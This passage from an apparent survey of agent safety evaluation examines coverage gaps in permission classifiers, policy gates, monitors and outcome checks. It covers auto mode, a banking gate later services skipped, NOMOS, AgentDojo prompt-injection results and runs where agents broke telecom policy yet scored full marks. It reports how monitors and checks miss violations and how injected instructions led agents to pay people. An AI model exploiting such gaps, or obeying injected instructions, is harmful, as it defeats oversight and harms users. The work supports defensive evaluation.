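The version-control argument is a good one for ordinary programming. If the agent ruins a source file that the programmer had already saved to the repository, the damage appears in the list of changes and the programmer can easily restore the old version. Many bad edits would count for very little if they were weighted by harm. If all 51 dangerous edits in the stress test were excluded as harmless, the rate over the remaining 91 actions, all of which were examined, would be 70.3%. The 81.0% rate gives every edit the same weight as a shell command.

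Ji and colleagues reply that the argument is weaker when the project directory contains files that a running system acts on, as in configuration management or data pipelines, and when the edits happen in an automated session. If an edit to a job list makes the cluster cancel a job, restoring the list doesn't recover the lost hours of computation. But their test may exaggerate how often an edit can do this kind of damage, because they kept the contents of the simulated cloud storage in an editable file inside the project. With a real storage service, editing a local list would normally leave the stored files untouched.

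Auto mode's exemption for edits also has exceptions. Anthropic's current product documentation, *permission modes*, lists protected paths, and writes to these go to the classifier. The classifier checks some other edits later. It is supposed to block the agent from committing or pushing a changed script that would send secrets out of the repository when it runs. A later check like this helps when the harm needs a further step, but it comes too late if a live system reads the edited file directly.

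### The classifier against human reviewers

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the decision with an experiment on 1,053 paid testers recruited by a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not what was being evaluated. They worked in an artificial environment rather than on their own projects. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would never run.

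The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Only auto mode stopped 800 of them, and only the tester stopped six. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

This is strong evidence that people who answer permission requests in bulk miss most of the dangerous ones, although testers who had nothing at stake may have been less careful than a programmer would be with a real codebase. The experiment can't show how coverage affects the comparison, because every dangerous command arrived in a permission request, which gave both the testers and the classifier 100% coverage by design. Neither has full coverage in normal use. With manual approval, Claude Code also asks about most file edits, while auto mode lets edits inside the project through.

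Based on the published numbers, the exemption removes a good part of auto mode's lead, but it would have to be far larger to remove all of it. If people also caught 13.6% of dangerous edits, auto mode would stop more of the dangerous actions than people would as long as more than about 15% of them (13.6 divided by 89) reached its classifier. In the stress test, 64% did. With that share, and a classifier that blocks 89% of what it examines, auto mode would stop 57% of dangerous actions.

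Users also exempt some actions from manual approval. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval, and that 25% of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off. A fair comparison with manual approval would have to include what happens in those cases.

Anthropic's second comparison is closer to an end-to-end one. Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, judging how severe the harm was and whether the user had asked for it. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained severe harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Because the grading covers entire sessions, it can include harm from actions that skipped the classifier, as long as the safety systems flagged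 the session. But users chose the mode themselves, and Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to production systems, so the manual sessions may have contained more opportunities for severe harm. Both percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, and the rates among all sessions could be very different.

### A gate that later services never called

Anthropic chose to exempt edits, but coverage can also fall without anyone choosing it. Microsoft's *One requirement, many failure paths* shows this with a demonstration banking agent. A gate for deposit accounts required verified authorisation before the agent could touch a sensitive customer's account. The gate was a fixed rule running on the server, and its developers had tested it. When the bank opened a new deposit account for a VIP customer, the gate covered it automatically, but the services added later for loans, brokerage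 and client records never called the gate.

Microsoft found the gap because it generated its tests from the bank's general requirement rather than from the gate. The requirement was that the agent needs verified authorisation before it reads or changes any record with a sensitive risk rating. It didn't mention deposits, so the test conversations covered all four kinds of record. On a fixed set of 72 prompts, the agent broke the requirement in 8% of cases. Stricter instructions to the model reduced this to 6%, and a shared rule for every service reduced it to zero. None of the three versions failed on legitimate requests. Tests of the deposit service alone would presumably have found nothing wrong. The agent is a demonstration and the prompts are synthetic, so the 8% doesn't show how common such gaps are in real banks.

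The shared rule could lose coverage in much the same way. It relies on a field called `risk_tier` that each service attaches to its records. In Microsoft's published code, a record without this field counts as "standard", and the check on reading data applies only to tools on a list. If a fifth service left out the field, or if nobody added its tool to the list, the agent could read a VIP customer's records there without authorisation. If a missing field counted as "restricted" instead, leaving it out would cause refused requests, which somebody would probably complain about within a day.

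### How coverage changes as an agent gains tools

Each service the bank added without connecting it to the gate lowered coverage, as the loyalty system did for the refund agent. The violation rate on covered actions could stay the same, and the gate's logs wouldn't show the drop in coverage because they contain only the actions it examined.

The bank's gate covered a new service only if the developers remembered to connect it. In Claude Code, by contrast, the classifier receives every action that no rule exempts, so it covers new tools by default. This is safer, but new tools have still opened gaps. One of them, Monitor, runs commands through the shell. Anthropic notes that before version 2.1.236, a user's rule allowing Monitor stayed in force in auto mode. Monitor's commands could then run without review, even though auto mode already suspended rules that gave blanket access to the shell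 itself.

A feature called Code Mode makes coverage harder to define. The agent writes a program that calls several tools, and the classifier examines the program once before it runs but doesn't examine the individual calls. Coverage is complete if we count programs, but it could be close to zero if we count tool calls. One review may be enough if the code specifies exactly what the program will do. But if the program chooses which files to delete while it is running, the classifier has to evaluate it before those files are determined.

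The tools an agent has in an evaluation therefore affect what the result means. Wu and colleagues built a gate called Caper that runs each shell command in a sandbox, gives a second model a report of what the command did, and restores the earlier state if that model flags the command. On 682 tasks, 6.7% of runs with Caper ended in harm, compared with at least 14.8% for each of six existing systems. The agent in Caper's runs had only the shell, so it couldn't edit a file without going through the gate. The 6.7% is therefore an end-to-end rate for shell-only agents. If the agent also had an editing tool that bypassed Caper, it would have a separate violation rate for unchecked edits, which these tasks can't measure.

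## Rules and facts that the defence lacks

Even a gate that examines every action will miss some violations, because it can block an action only if it has a rule against that action and the facts needed to apply the rule. The shop's refunds for damaged goods showed both gaps. Rule coverage is the share of a policy's rules that the gate can check. Fact coverage is the share of violations for which the gate has all the facts it needs.

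### Which rules a program can check

Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, reviewed 80 benchmarks that test the safety or security of agents and found that 49 give the agent no safety rules and 19 give only broad goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe". Only seven state rules precise enough to verify against a record of what the agent did.

They then studied three policies in detail: the airline policy of τ²-bench, the policy of CAR-bench (a voice assistant for drivers), and one they had language models write for MedAgentBench (an assistant for medical records). They set aside sentences that don't constrain the agent, such as background information, and judged whether ordinary program code could enforce each remaining requirement.

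| | Requirements | Enforceable by code | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (airline) | 51 | 42 | 82% |
| CAR-bench | 18 | 17 | 94% |
| MedAgentBench | 57 | 34 | 60% |
| All | 126 | 93 | 74% |

Hong and colleagues call these checks symbolic guardrails. Most are simple. For example, the program compares the customer's ID with the ticket owner's before cancelling a ticket. Only five of the 93 requirements need a more complex check, such as tracking the order of calls or where information flows.

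The other 33 requirements concern tone, invented information, the order of steps in a procedure, and common sense. For instance, a medical assistant should stay neutral, and an airline agent shouldn't offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks. Some of these become enforceable if the company rewrites them. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking compensation until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". A program can check that, but a customer who writes "I'd like some money back" would get nothing, so the company has increased coverage by adopting a different rule.

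The 74% counts every requirement once, so it isn't the share of violations that code could prevent. An agent might break one unenforceable rule daily and never break most of the enforceable ones. The figure also includes every requirement that engineers could enforce, whether or not they have built a check for it. For MedAgentBench, Hong and colleagues built checks for 23 of the 34 enforceable requirements. The benchmark already enforced one, and the other ten needed medical knowledge that the team lacked, such as the right dosage units for each drug.

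Without guardrails, between 20% and 78% of runs broke at least one of the requirements that the checks cover, depending on the model and the benchmark. With guardrails, Hong and colleagues list 0% for every model and benchmark, but they didn't measure this figure. It follows from the design, because the guardrails reject exactly the calls that would count as violations. For MedAgentBench, the 0% covers 23 of 57 requirements, or 40%.

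CAR-bench allows a partial comparison because it separately scores whether a run followed the whole policy, relying partly on a language model's judgement. This score rose from 83% to 97% with the guardrails. About 3% of runs still failed, although the guardrails' own count is zero. Some of those failures may be judging errors. Task success rose on all three benchmarks, although not always by a statistically significant amount, so the guardrails didn't make the agents less useful.

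### How clauses drop out in translation

Yu and colleagues built NOMOS, a compiler that turns a written policy into rules for a gate, and their records show where clauses get lost. The program first splits the policy into clauses. For each clause, a language model then picks a condition from a fixed list written by a person and proposes which tools the condition should guard. For example, "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" becomes a rule that blocks the tool for changing flights whenever the reservation is in basic economy. The model does this five times. Ordinary code rejects or repairs proposals that couldn't work and keeps those that win a majority.

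The repairs matter a lot. The retail policy requires the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of a conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two that authenticate customers, so the agent could never have served anyone. When Yu and colleagues switched off all the checks, eight of 14 airline rules and three of five retail rules couldn't function.

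A rule that never blocks anything can go unnoticed. Yu and colleagues found several such rules on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in material that the agent reads. In the benchmark's office-work tasks, the model attached a rule about unknown recipients to the email tool. The list of rules therefore made the tool look covered, but the rule had no effect because it reads an argument called `recipient` and the tool's argument is called `recipients`. Five of the six links between rules and tools in that rule set failed for the same reason. Attacks succeeded in 7.7% of cases with the gate and 7.3% without it. After a check for mismatched argument names was added, no attack succeeded in the office-work tasks, although the model had also produced a slightly different rule set.

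A policy clause can also be missing from the defence because the model never proposed a rule for it. The model proposed rules for only six of the eight sections of the airline policy and eight of the 12 sections of the retail policy. The finished gates had ten rules for the airline policy and five for the retail policy.

### What the gate still let through

Yu and colleagues measured violations with separate, hand-written rules for 16 airline clauses and 11 retail clauses. Measuring with the gate's own rules would have been circular. The three violations that remained on the airline tasks (3 of 116 state-changing calls, down from 234 of 353) all concerned baggage charges. On the retail tasks, violations fell from 188 of 611 calls (30.8%) to 40 of 582 (6.9%). The 40 have these causes:

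| Cause | Violations |
|---|---|
| No rule on where a refund may go, or against exchanging an item for itself | 21 |
| Confirmation rule not attached to the tool that changes a customer's address | 13 |
| No rule that the agent must look up the order first | 5 |
| Live gate admitted a call that its rules forbid | 1 |

The 13 include four later changes that the gate allowed because it hadn't recorded that an address change had already used up the customer's confirmation. Missing rules and missing links thus account for 39 of the 40 violations. If Yu and colleagues had counted only breaches of the gate's own rules, they would have reported one violation in 582 calls, or 0.2%, instead of 6.9%. The 6.9% also depends on which clauses the evaluators wrote down. It was 3.3% until they added the two clauses in the table's first row to their checker.

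Translation can also make a rule too broad. The basic-economy rule blocks every use of the tool for changing flights, including cabin upgrades on the same flights, which the policy permits. The hand-written rules contain the same mistake. Ten of the 234 airline violations without the gate consisted only of such upgrades, and leaving them out lowers the baseline from 66.3% to 63.5%.

### One confirmation or several

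Both policies require the agent to get the customer's confirmation before it changes anything. If an agent lists three changes and the customer answers "yes", Yu and colleagues' checker applies the confirmation only to the first change and counts the other two as violations. Under a more lenient reading, which they call the batch reading, one "yes" covers all the changes the agent listed.

| | One confirmation per change: without gate | With gate | One per batch: without gate | With gate |
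|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 66.3% | 2.6% | 36.8% | 2.6% |
| Retail | 30.8% | 6.9% | 13.6% | 5.3% |

The choice of reading mostly changes how many violations are counted without the gate. On the airline tasks, about 100 of those 234 violations disappear under the batch reading, and the gate's reduction shrinks from 26-fold to 14-fold. On the retail tasks, it shrinks from 4.5-fold to 2.6-fold. The gate helps under either reading, but a large part of the headline reduction comes from second and third changes that the customer may well have agreed to. Yu and colleagues think the policy's wording supports the stricter reading. A company that writes its own policy can specify which reading it means.

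### Fewer calls and safe completion

A gate can lower the violation rate just by making the agent less active, since an agent that did nothing would never break a rule. This is a concern on the airline tasks, where the gated agent made a third as many changes as the ungated one. On the retail tasks, inactivity explains very little of the drop in violations. The gate reduced violations from 0.41 to 0.09 per run, while changes fell only from 1.34 to 1.28.

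Yu and colleagues address this objection more generally by calculating safe completion, the share of runs in which the agent completes the task and breaks none of the encoded clauses. They ran both sets of tasks with Google's small open model gemma-4-26B and repeated the airline tasks with Meta's Llama-3.3-70B.

| | Completed: without gate | With gate | Completed safely: without gate | With gate |
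|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, Gemma | 39.2% | 47.6% | 32.4% | 47.6% |
| Retail, Gemma | 52.4% | 50.2% | 41.0% | 47.8% |
| Airline, Llama | 22.8% | 46.8% | 18.4% | 46.8% |

On the retail tasks, the agent succeeded in 229 runs with the gate and 239 without it, but only 11 of the 229 successes included a violation, compared with 52 of the 239, so safe completion rose by 6.8 points. This gain depends on how the confirmation clause is read. Under the batch reading, the ungated agent already completed 47.1% of runs safely, and the remaining difference of 0.7 points could easily be due to chance. The airline gains are significant under both readings.

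The Llama result also depends on the kind of task. With the gate, the agent completed 117 of 250 runs but made only 28 changes, so at least 89 of the successes involved no change. Some customers in τ²-bench ask for things that the policy forbids, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket, and the agent succeeds by refusing. Blocking forbidden calls is very effective on such tasks. A company whose customers mostly ask for permitted changes would probably see a smaller gain in safe completion.

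### Attacks and unnamed payees

In AgentDojo's banking tasks, an agent handles payments for a user while reading bills and other documents, some of which contain an attacker's instructions. AgentDojo has no written policy, so Yu and colleagues wrote a one-page policy, which NOMOS compiled into three rules. The most important rule allows payments only to people named by the user or already in the transaction history.

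Without the gate, the attacker succeeded in 134 of 288 runs (46.5%). With the gate, the attacker never succeeded, even though the agent attempted the attacker's call in 122 runs, so the model's caution alone does not explain the result.

The rule limits who can receive money, but it can't check whether the user asked for a particular payment. In eight of the 288 gated runs, the attack led the agent to pay someone already in the history. With Llama, this happened in 11 of 140 runs, and the payments totalled $41,250. AgentDojo doesn't count these runs as successful attacks because the attacker didn't achieve their goal. Yu and colleagues suggest a rule that ties each payment to a request for it, but they haven't tested this rule.

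They also ran the gate on AgentDojo's travel tasks, where five of 140 attacks succeeded. In four of the five, the attacker only wanted the agent to recommend a hotel in its reply, and no gate on tool calls can prevent that. In the fifth, the agent created a calendar entry that the user hadn't requested. The written policy forbade this, but the compiled rule checked only that the user had asked for some change.

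Refusing whatever the user didn't name can also stop an agent from doing ordinary tasks. In Slack, a workplace chat program, the success rate of attacks fell from 70.5% to zero, but success on ordinary tasks fell from 90.5% to 14.3%. Ordinary tasks there often require an agent to act on names and addresses it finds by reading, which the attacks also make it do.

In the automatic version of Progent, an earlier defence, a language model writes a new policy for each user request. Yu and colleagues ran this version on the same banking tasks, and 16 of 288 attacks succeeded (5.6%). Twelve of these came from two tasks, one where the user asks the agent to pay a bill as it did last month and one where the user asks it to pay a bill stored in a file. Neither request names the payee's account, so a policy written from the request can't restrict the payment to the right account. The other four successful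 attacks were in refund tasks, where the recipient comes from the transaction history.

In all of these tasks, the NOMOS gate refused every payment to the attacker. But it also refused the legitimate payment of the bill in the file, because the right account number appears nowhere else. Both defences lacked this fact, but they acted differently without it. Yu and colleagues ran a competitor's system on their own small model, so the size of the difference may not generalise. Progent's developers report that 1.0% of attacks succeed with generated policies and none with hand-written ones.

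### Errors that task state can't reveal

A gate can recognise some violations from the state of the task alone, meaning a record of which steps the agent has finished. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) built a gate for such violations in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* Their test projects consist of steps such as choosing a vendor and placing an order. A simulated user asks for the steps out of sequence, cancels some and occasionally wants one redone.

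A program records whether each step is open, blocked by an unfinished step, done or cancelled. It marks a step as done only when it has a receipt for the work. The gate refuses any step that is blocked or cancelled, and any finished step that the user hasn't asked to have redone. Qwen3-235B, a large open model, completed 38% of projects without error when it had only the conversation to go on, and 55% when it also saw an accurate checklist. With the gate, which also told it each turn what the record implied, it completed 98%. (The model wasn't using step-by-step reasoning, which narrows the gap.)

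The gate can't correct an agent that skips a step or refuses to redo one, because it can only block actions, not start them. It also allows an open step that nobody requested. A stricter version compares each step with the user's request, but it depends on a language model to match the two. On PM-Bench, a benchmark where the agent must recognise a cue in free text, enforcing that model's judgement made a smaller agent do worse than it did with the conversation alone.

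Such a gate helps more when the agent often makes errors that the gate can detect. Zhang and colleagues also built one from τ²-bench's airline policy. It raised the large model's success rate from 39% to 54% but made no difference to a smaller model that rarely broke the policy.

Even a formal proof can leave some properties uncovered. Moon and Varshney (2026) prove in *Containment Verification* that an agent framework enforces its policy whatever the model does, but the proof covers only properties that can be expressed in terms of actions and system state, so it doesn't cover truthfulness.

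### When the facts are missing

*Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* tests cases in which the user means well and the agent sees nothing suspicious. In one, a user asks an agent to share the onboarding folder with a new engineer. One file in it, the "Team Reference Sheet", contains pay information restricted to managers and the personnel department. Neither its name nor its location reveals this. To stop the agent, a checker needs a record of who may read the file and what the recipient's job is.

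The paper defines fact coverage as follows. Let V be a set of violations, F(v) the facts needed to recognise a violation v, and Facts(W) the facts in the organisation's records W. Then

Coverage(W, V) = |{v ∈ V : F(v) ⊆ Facts(W)}| / |V|.

A violation counts towards coverage only if every fact it requires is on record. For example, if a file's restriction is recorded but the recipient's job is not, a violation that depends on both is uncovered. A checker's recall, the share of violations it catches, can't exceed coverage. If 20 out of 100 violations each depend on a missing fact, a checker can catch at most 80, however good its rules are.

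This limit applies to a checker that allows an action when a fact is missing. One that blocks the action instead could catch the other 20, but it would also block some harmless actions. Agents can also avoid some violations by being cautious. When the experimenters put general policy rules in the agents' instructions, but no facts about particular files or people, the violation rate in the risky cases fell from 95.3% to 40.7%. The effect varied greatly between models, and one of the five still committed a violation in 85% of the risky cases.

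In the deletion test described earlier, which removes people, files and other entities from the records at random, recall fell as follows:

| Entities kept | Average recall | Range over 50 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100.0% | 100% |
| 90% | 86.8% | 65.0–100% |
| 80% | 79.6% | 56.7–98.3% |
| 60% | 62.4% | 35.0–80.0% |
| 40% | 42.5% | 28.3–63.3% |
| 20% | 29.3% | 20.0–43.3% |
| 0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |

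The left-hand column, which the paper labels "coverage", gives the share of entities kept, not the quantity in the formula. A fifth of the violations need no entity records, because the checker can recognise them from where the conversation began. With 60% of entities kept, we would expect a recall of 68% if each of the other violations depended on one entity, and about 49% if each depended on two. The observed recall of 62.4% is in between, which suggests a mixture.

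The wide ranges show that recall depends heavily on which entities are missing. Deleting the best-connected outside contact lowered recall by 23.3 points, while deleting any one of eight other entities made no difference. Deleting the label that marks people and files as internal or external, across all records, reduced recall to 40%. Knowing that a company's records are 90% complete therefore tells us fairly little about how many violations it could detect.

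In the benchmark itself, coverage was 1.0 because its designers put every necessary fact in the records. The checker still missed 37 of the 304 violations that the five models committed, a recall of 88%. Of these, 24 were in cases designed to be risky, and in ten of those the checker asked for clarification instead of blocking. The other 13 were in cases designed to be safe, where the agent did something the checker's rules didn't cover. The facts were available in all 37 cases, so the misses came from the checker's rules. The deletion test starts from 100% recall, so it excludes these misses. A real company with incomplete records would have both missing facts and inadequate rules.

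### Facts from earlier in the run

Whether an action breaks a rule may also depend on what the agent did earlier. Suppose a marketing agent reads a confidential pricing document, drafts a promotional email, and then uploads the draft to an outside mailing service. The upload looks routine, and it would be harmless if the agent hadn't copied anything from the pricing document.

*LatentRiskBench* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2026) tests this with pairs of runs that end in the same action, which breaks the policy in only one of them. A language model flagged 9% of 100 violations when it saw only the final action, and 96% when it also saw the earlier steps and was told to reconstruct the relevant state. It also cleared 94% of the harmless counterparts, so it wasn't just flagging everything.

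They then used this auditor to measure residual risk, the share of risky runs in which a violation remains despite a defence. They separate risks visible in a single step, risks visible in the final action, and risks that depend on the state of the run.

| Defence | Visible in one step | Revealed by final action | Dependent on state | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 100% | 100% | 96% |
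| Keyword filter | 50% | 92% | 100% | 78% |
| Rules for single steps | 13% | 76% | 100% | 59% |
| Rules for whole runs | 17% | 50% | 92% | 50% |
| Language-model judge | 10% | 25% | 67% | 32% |
| GuardAgent | 8% | 17% | 39% | 20% |

The rules for single steps stop most of the visible risks but none of the state-dependent ones. The rules for whole runs can check earlier steps but not what those steps imply, for example that a draft now contains confidential prices, and they fail to stop 92% of the state-dependent violations. GuardAgent, which uses a language model to reason about the run, has the best result in every column.

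The overall figure is an average of the three columns, weighted by the number of test runs in each. The published totals fit weights of roughly 40%, 30% and 30%. For GuardAgent, this gives 0.4 × 8% + 0.3 × 17% + 0.3 × 39%, or 20%. Cong and colleagues also describe the benchmark's main set as 100 state-dependent runs and 24 with locally visible risks. At those proportions, GuardAgent's overall residual risk would be 33% to 35%, depending on how the 24 divide between the first two columns.

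Other workloads would change the totals much more. If 90% of a company's risky runs were visible in one step and the rest were split evenly, the rules for single steps would leave a residual risk of about 21%. If 80% depended on state and the rest were split evenly, the same rules would leave about 89%. The ranking can change too. In the first case, the rules for single steps would do slightly better than the rules for whole runs (21% against 22%), although they do worse in the published total.

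Over four weeks, Cong and colleagues also audited a marketing agent that an online retailer was using. Of its workflows, 8% ended in a policy violation, but the residual risk was 61%. The two figures count different things. The 8% is a share of all workflows and includes only violations that had already happened. The benchmark defines residual risk as a share of risky runs, and it includes actions that would break the policy if they went ahead, such as sending a draft that contains restricted information. To work out deployed risk from the 61%, the retailer would need to know what share of all runs are risky and how often such a draft is sent.

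## Violations that the evaluation does not look for

Evaluations also have limited coverage, because each check detects only certain kinds of failure and evaluators count a run as clean when no check flags it. If the shop's evaluators checked only that every customer ended up with the right refund, they would pass an agent that also read out another customer's address. That violation would be missing from r_c, r_u and R, even though the run is in the denominator.

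Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, applied four checks to the same 456 runs to see what each one adds. The developers of τ²-bench had released recordings of these runs, which cover 114 telecom tasks with four runs each. In these tasks, an agent helps a simulated customer whose phone has lost service, mobile data or picture messaging. The agent ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, and GPT-4.1 played the customer.

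### Four checks on the same runs

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) defines success in a telecom task by conditions on the final state, for example that the customer's phone has a signal. According to Huang, the benchmark's check can also require particular actions, such as a transfer to a human, but it cannot require that something did not happen.

The second check is a program that reads the whole record of a run and tests it against 20 rules from the telecom policy and its troubleshooting guide.

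The third question is whether the agent's actions are based on facts that nothing later in the conversation has corrected or contradicted. A full version would record which facts support each action and which earlier facts those depend on, so that when one fact is overturned, everything that depends on it also counts as unsupported. Huang used two simple tests instead. Before the agent tells a customer that the fault is fixed, it must have seen a healthy diagnostic result since its last change. Before it sells extra data, it must have read that the customer's allowance has run out.

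The last is an early-warning monitor, which reads a run in progress and estimates whether the run will fail. Huang trained the monitor on the outcome check's results.

| Check | What it reads | What it can't detect | Runs flagged | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome check | Final state and required actions | How the agent got there | 231 | 231 |
| Rule checker | The complete record | Rules not on its list; the agent's reasons | 338 | 391 |
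| Support check | What the agent knew at each decision | Whether a well-supported action is correct or allowed | 117 | 401 |
| Early-warning monitor | The run so far | Any failure missing from its training labels | 183 | 407 |

Each of the four checks flagged some runs that the other three did not. In one of the seven runs that only the outcome check flagged, the agent worked for 49 steps without breaking a rule or making a false claim, but never fixed the fault.

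The support check detects a different kind of mistake. In one run the agent read that the customer had used 8.7 of 15 GB, said that the limit wasn't the problem, and tried several other repairs. It then read the same figure again, told the customer there was plenty of data left, and sold them another gigabyte for $2. The sale complied with every rule on extra data, because the agent had looked up the usage and the price and had stayed under the 2 GB maximum. The run had already failed the outcome check, but neither that check nor the rules could detect the pointless sale. In 112 of the 117 runs that the support check flagged, the agent declared a fault fixed without a healthy diagnostic result.

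The final step, from 401 to 407, is weaker evidence than the others. The monitor predicts failures of the outcome check, but all six runs it added had passed that check, so they count as false alarms. Nothing else in the study indicates that anything went wrong in them.

### A restored line that scored full marks

The telecom policy lets the agent lift the suspension of a phone line once the customer has paid all overdue bills, unless the line's contract has ended. In one run, the agent looked up a suspended line and read that the contract had ended on 31 January 2025, more than three weeks before the date in the scenario. It then took payment for an overdue bill, restored the line at step 28, and transferred the customer to a human at step 37.

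The benchmark gave this run a perfect score because its check required only the transfer, which took place. The restoration earlier in the run did not affect the score.

A record of an ended contract came up in 32 of the 456 runs, and the agent restored the line in 30 of them. The agent therefore broke this rule in 6.6% of all runs, but in 94% of the runs where the rule applied. The outcome check passed 22 of the 30. An evaluator relying on it would have seen eight failed runs and no sign that they involved contracts.

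*BTS-AgentBench* (2026) gives similar examples from other benchmarks. It pairs a compliant version of a case with one that breaks a rule, and submits both to the benchmark's official scoring. On τ³-bench, a later benchmark in the same series, an agent that refuses an ineligible cancellation and one that agrees to it both score 1.0. There are only six pairs, selected to make the point, so they show that such gaps exist but not how common they are.

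### Why the monitor missed all 30

The monitor detected 161 of the 231 outcome failures but none of the 30 forbidden restorations. It missed the restorations because its training labels marked 22 of those 30 runs as successes. Runs with a forbidden restoration passed the outcome check more often (73%) than runs in general (49%), so restoring an expired line is weakly correlated with success in the labels. This probably also explains why the monitor did not flag the eight runs that failed.

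The recordings did contain the necessary information. When Huang trained the same kind of monitor on violations of the contract rule, it detected 22 of the 30, although 42 of its 64 alarms were false. A second set of released runs, with GPT-4.1 as the agent and a more detailed troubleshooting guide, contained 22 forbidden restorations. A monitor trained on outcomes detected none of them, one trained on rule violations detected all 22, and one trained on the contract rule alone detected 20.

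A better predictor of outcomes would presumably miss the same violations. Huang's monitor is a simple substitute for the one in *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which ranked risky moments better than every competing method in all 24 settings tested. But *PrefixGuard* also trained its monitor on whether runs finally succeeded or failed, so better ranking means closer agreement with the outcome check, not necessarily with the policy.

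Shared labels also make agreement between checks misleading. The monitor and the outcome check both flagged 161 runs, whereas independent checks with their flag rates would both have flagged about 93 (231 × 183 / 456). This overlap is not strong confirmation that the 161 runs were bad, because the monitor had learned from the outcome check and mostly repeated it. The rule checker and the outcome check both flagged 178 runs, close to the 171 expected from independence. These expected counts are rough, since the four runs of one task tend to resemble each other. The rule checker also contributed by far the most new information, with 95 runs that no other check flagged. The other three checks together flagged 312 runs.

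Huang tested the rule checker against a second, separately written one, and the two gave the same result for every rule in every run. Because both used the same 20 written rules, their agreement is evidence that the code is correct, but not that the rules reflect the policy correctly.

### The missing term

Let V be the event that a run violates the policy, and F the event that it fails the outcome check. Every violation occurs in a run that either fails the check or passes it, so

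P(V) = P(V and F) + P(V and not F).

Of the 30 runs that broke the contract rule, 8 failed the outcome check and 22 passed it. Across all the rules that Huang counted, 338 runs broke at least one, and 160 of these passed the check while 178 failed it. Those 160 runs are 71% of the 225 that passed.

Outcome testing limits only the violations that the outcome check catches. Suppose a company shows that its agent fails the check in at most 2% of runs. Then at most 2% of runs contain violations that the check catches, but violations that it misses could occur in anywhere from none to nearly all of the remaining runs. Huang proves that a bound on outcome failures gives no useful bound on violations unless the relationship between the two is also established. Running more outcome tests or predicting their results more accurately doesn't help.

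This is worse than with a fail-open gate, where the share of uncovered actions limited the rate of undetected violations, so 90% coverage left ten percentage points of uncertainty. When the evaluation does not look for a violation, the undetected rate can be as high as the share of runs that pass, so an agent with better outcome scores leaves more room for undetected violations.

The remedy is to look for violations among the passing runs. If F has a probability of at most u, and the probability that a run passes the check but violates the policy is at most b, then P(V) is at most u + b. With limits of 2% and 3%, the company could claim that at most 5% of runs violate the policy. If each limit holds with 95% confidence, the sum holds with at least 90% confidence, even if the two aren't independent. The sum is cautious because it counts every outcome failure as a violation, whereas 53 of the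 telecom runs failed without breaking a rule.

### A ledger of what the evidence covers

Huang organises the results in a ledger. The entry for each obligation lists the system, the requirement, the situations in which it applies, and the kind of evidence that would settle whether the system meets it. That evidence can be a guarantee for every run under stated assumptions, a clean result on a named set of tests, or a limit on the probability of a violation in use. An obligation is *addressed* if one of the available checks could supply the right kind of evidence, and *established* if that evidence has been obtained and is good enough. The rest are *unaddressed*.

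| Obligation | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Seven rules, such as selling at most 2 GB | Established on these runs | Each applied in at least 83 runs and was never broken |
| Thirteen rules, including the contract rule | Addressed, not established | Each was broken at least once |
| Every checked action rests on standing facts | Addressed, not established | 117 runs contain one that doesn't |
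| No restoration if the contract has really ended, whatever the record says | Unaddressed | No check has access to anything beyond the records |
| A limit on the probability of violating the policy in use | Unaddressed | No check supplies such a limit |
| Rules missing from the list | Unaddressed | No check tests them |

The two lower statuses call for different next steps. The contract rule needs a better agent or a gate. Huang's ledger lists the rule as conditionally established for a gated version of the agent, but does not extend that result to the original. The unaddressed obligations need a new kind of check. If the list of requirements is fixed, adding a check can only shorten the unaddressed part, but discovering a new requirement can lengthen it again.

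Even for the seven rules, "established" is a limited claim. The agent never broke the rule allowing only one tool call per message, which applied in all 456 runs, but that result covers only these runs. Another of the seven requires the agent to check a customer's usage before selling data. The agent obeyed it in all 181 runs where it applied, including the one run where it read that the customer had plenty of data and sold more anyway.

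### The 49 runs that no check flagged

By Huang's counts, nearly all of the remaining 49 runs, about 11% of the total, also broke a written rule. The policy forbids the agent from writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, and 452 of the 456 runs broke this rule. Huang left it out of the totals above, which cover the other 19 rules. Since only four runs obeyed it, at least 45 of the 49 unflagged runs broke it.

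Leaving the rule out is defensible, because including it would flag almost everything for a fault that rarely hurts a customer. But "no violation found" then depends on which rules were counted. Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026), in *Willful Disobedience*, included the rule. They had a language model extract rules from the agent's instructions and judge τ²-bench runs against them. Of 58 runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a perfect score, 48 contained at least one violation. The same formatting fault made up 449 of the 723 violations recorded for that model. They also warn that a model can file one instruction under two headings, so one fault can lower the score twice.

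Many of Huang's 407 flagged runs also contain nothing very serious. The evaluation found 540 violations of its 19 rules, counting each rule at most once per run. Of these, 307 come from four rules whose application depends on the cause of the customer's problem, which the evaluator knew and the agent did not. The most frequently broken of the four, with 132 violations, requires a check of the phone's network mode when that is relevant to the fault. Another 118 violations are failures to confirm that a SIM card works after the customer reinserts it. A missed diagnostic step can waste a customer's time, but it is much less serious than restoring a line that the policy says must stay suspended.

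Some failures would pass all four checks even if every rule counted. If someone gives an agent only true facts, selected to mislead it, the facts still hold and the agent may break no rule. Huang includes this case to show that the ledger covers only written requirements.

### Other rules and newer models

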